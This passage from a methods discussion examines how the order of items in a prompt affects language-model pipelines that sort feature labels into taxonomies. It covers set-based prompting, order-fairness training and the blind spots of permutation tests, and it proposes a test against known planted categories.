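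In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) use set-based prompting to remove the effect of the order of items listed in a prompt. A language model normally numbers the tokens in sequence and lets each one draw on all the earlier ones. Set-based prompting gives every item in the list the same starting number and stops the items from drawing on each other. The text after the list can draw on all the items, and it combines them by a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. They prove that the output probabilities then can't depend on the order of the items.

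McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, with the options as the items. Accuracy mostly stayed within the range that reordering the options produced in the unmodified models, but Llama 3's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was as low as with the worst order. When a model had to find a fact in ten documents, processing a few groups of documents in parallel worked better than processing all ten in parallel. They didn't test the method on building categories, where the loss could be greater because the model reads each label without reference to its neighbours.

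The method also needs control over the model's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely allow. Numbering the items by position reintroduces the order, so the guarantee no longer holds. A growing-list pipeline would still read its batches in sequence. Even with the whole list in one prompt, the method would remove only the order effect. The model would still sample its first category name at random and build on it, so two runs can produce different taxonomies.

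Training can make a model less sensitive to order, but it can also make the model less accurate. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3.2-3B on eight reordered copies of each maths problem raised the consistency of its answers from 57% to 59% but cut its accuracy from 23% to 14%. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are both correct and stable. The risk is strong for taxonomies because this method needs correct answers to learn from, which a list of features does not provide.

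### Biases that every order shares

The permutation test can only detect differences between orders, so it misses any influence that is the same in all of them, such as a very specific example name ("say California") or an instruction telling the explainer to focus on individual tokens. A pipeline that returns the same bad taxonomy for every order therefore passes, with every distance zero, T = 0 and p = 1. Freezing the labels in the first step makes the test fair, but it also hides any problems that arose before that step, including features that another dictionary wouldn't contain.

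*Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes a similar point about statistical topic models. Researchers usually judge a model's stability by how well repeated runs agree, but agreement doesn't show that the runs found the right topics. The paper proposes a measure that combines agreement between runs with accuracy on simulated documents whose topics are known.

A researcher could write 200 feature labels from ten categories chosen in advance, run them through the pipeline in several orders, and compare the resulting taxonomies with each other and with the original categories. If the taxonomies matched each other but not the original categories, the pipeline would have a bias that shuffling alone would not reveal. Failing this test would be stronger evidence than passing it, because invented labels tend to be tidier than real ones and a real dictionary may not have ten clear categories. Varying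 the prompt, the explainer and the model that does the sorting would test real features more directly, although models trained on similar text may share the same preferences.
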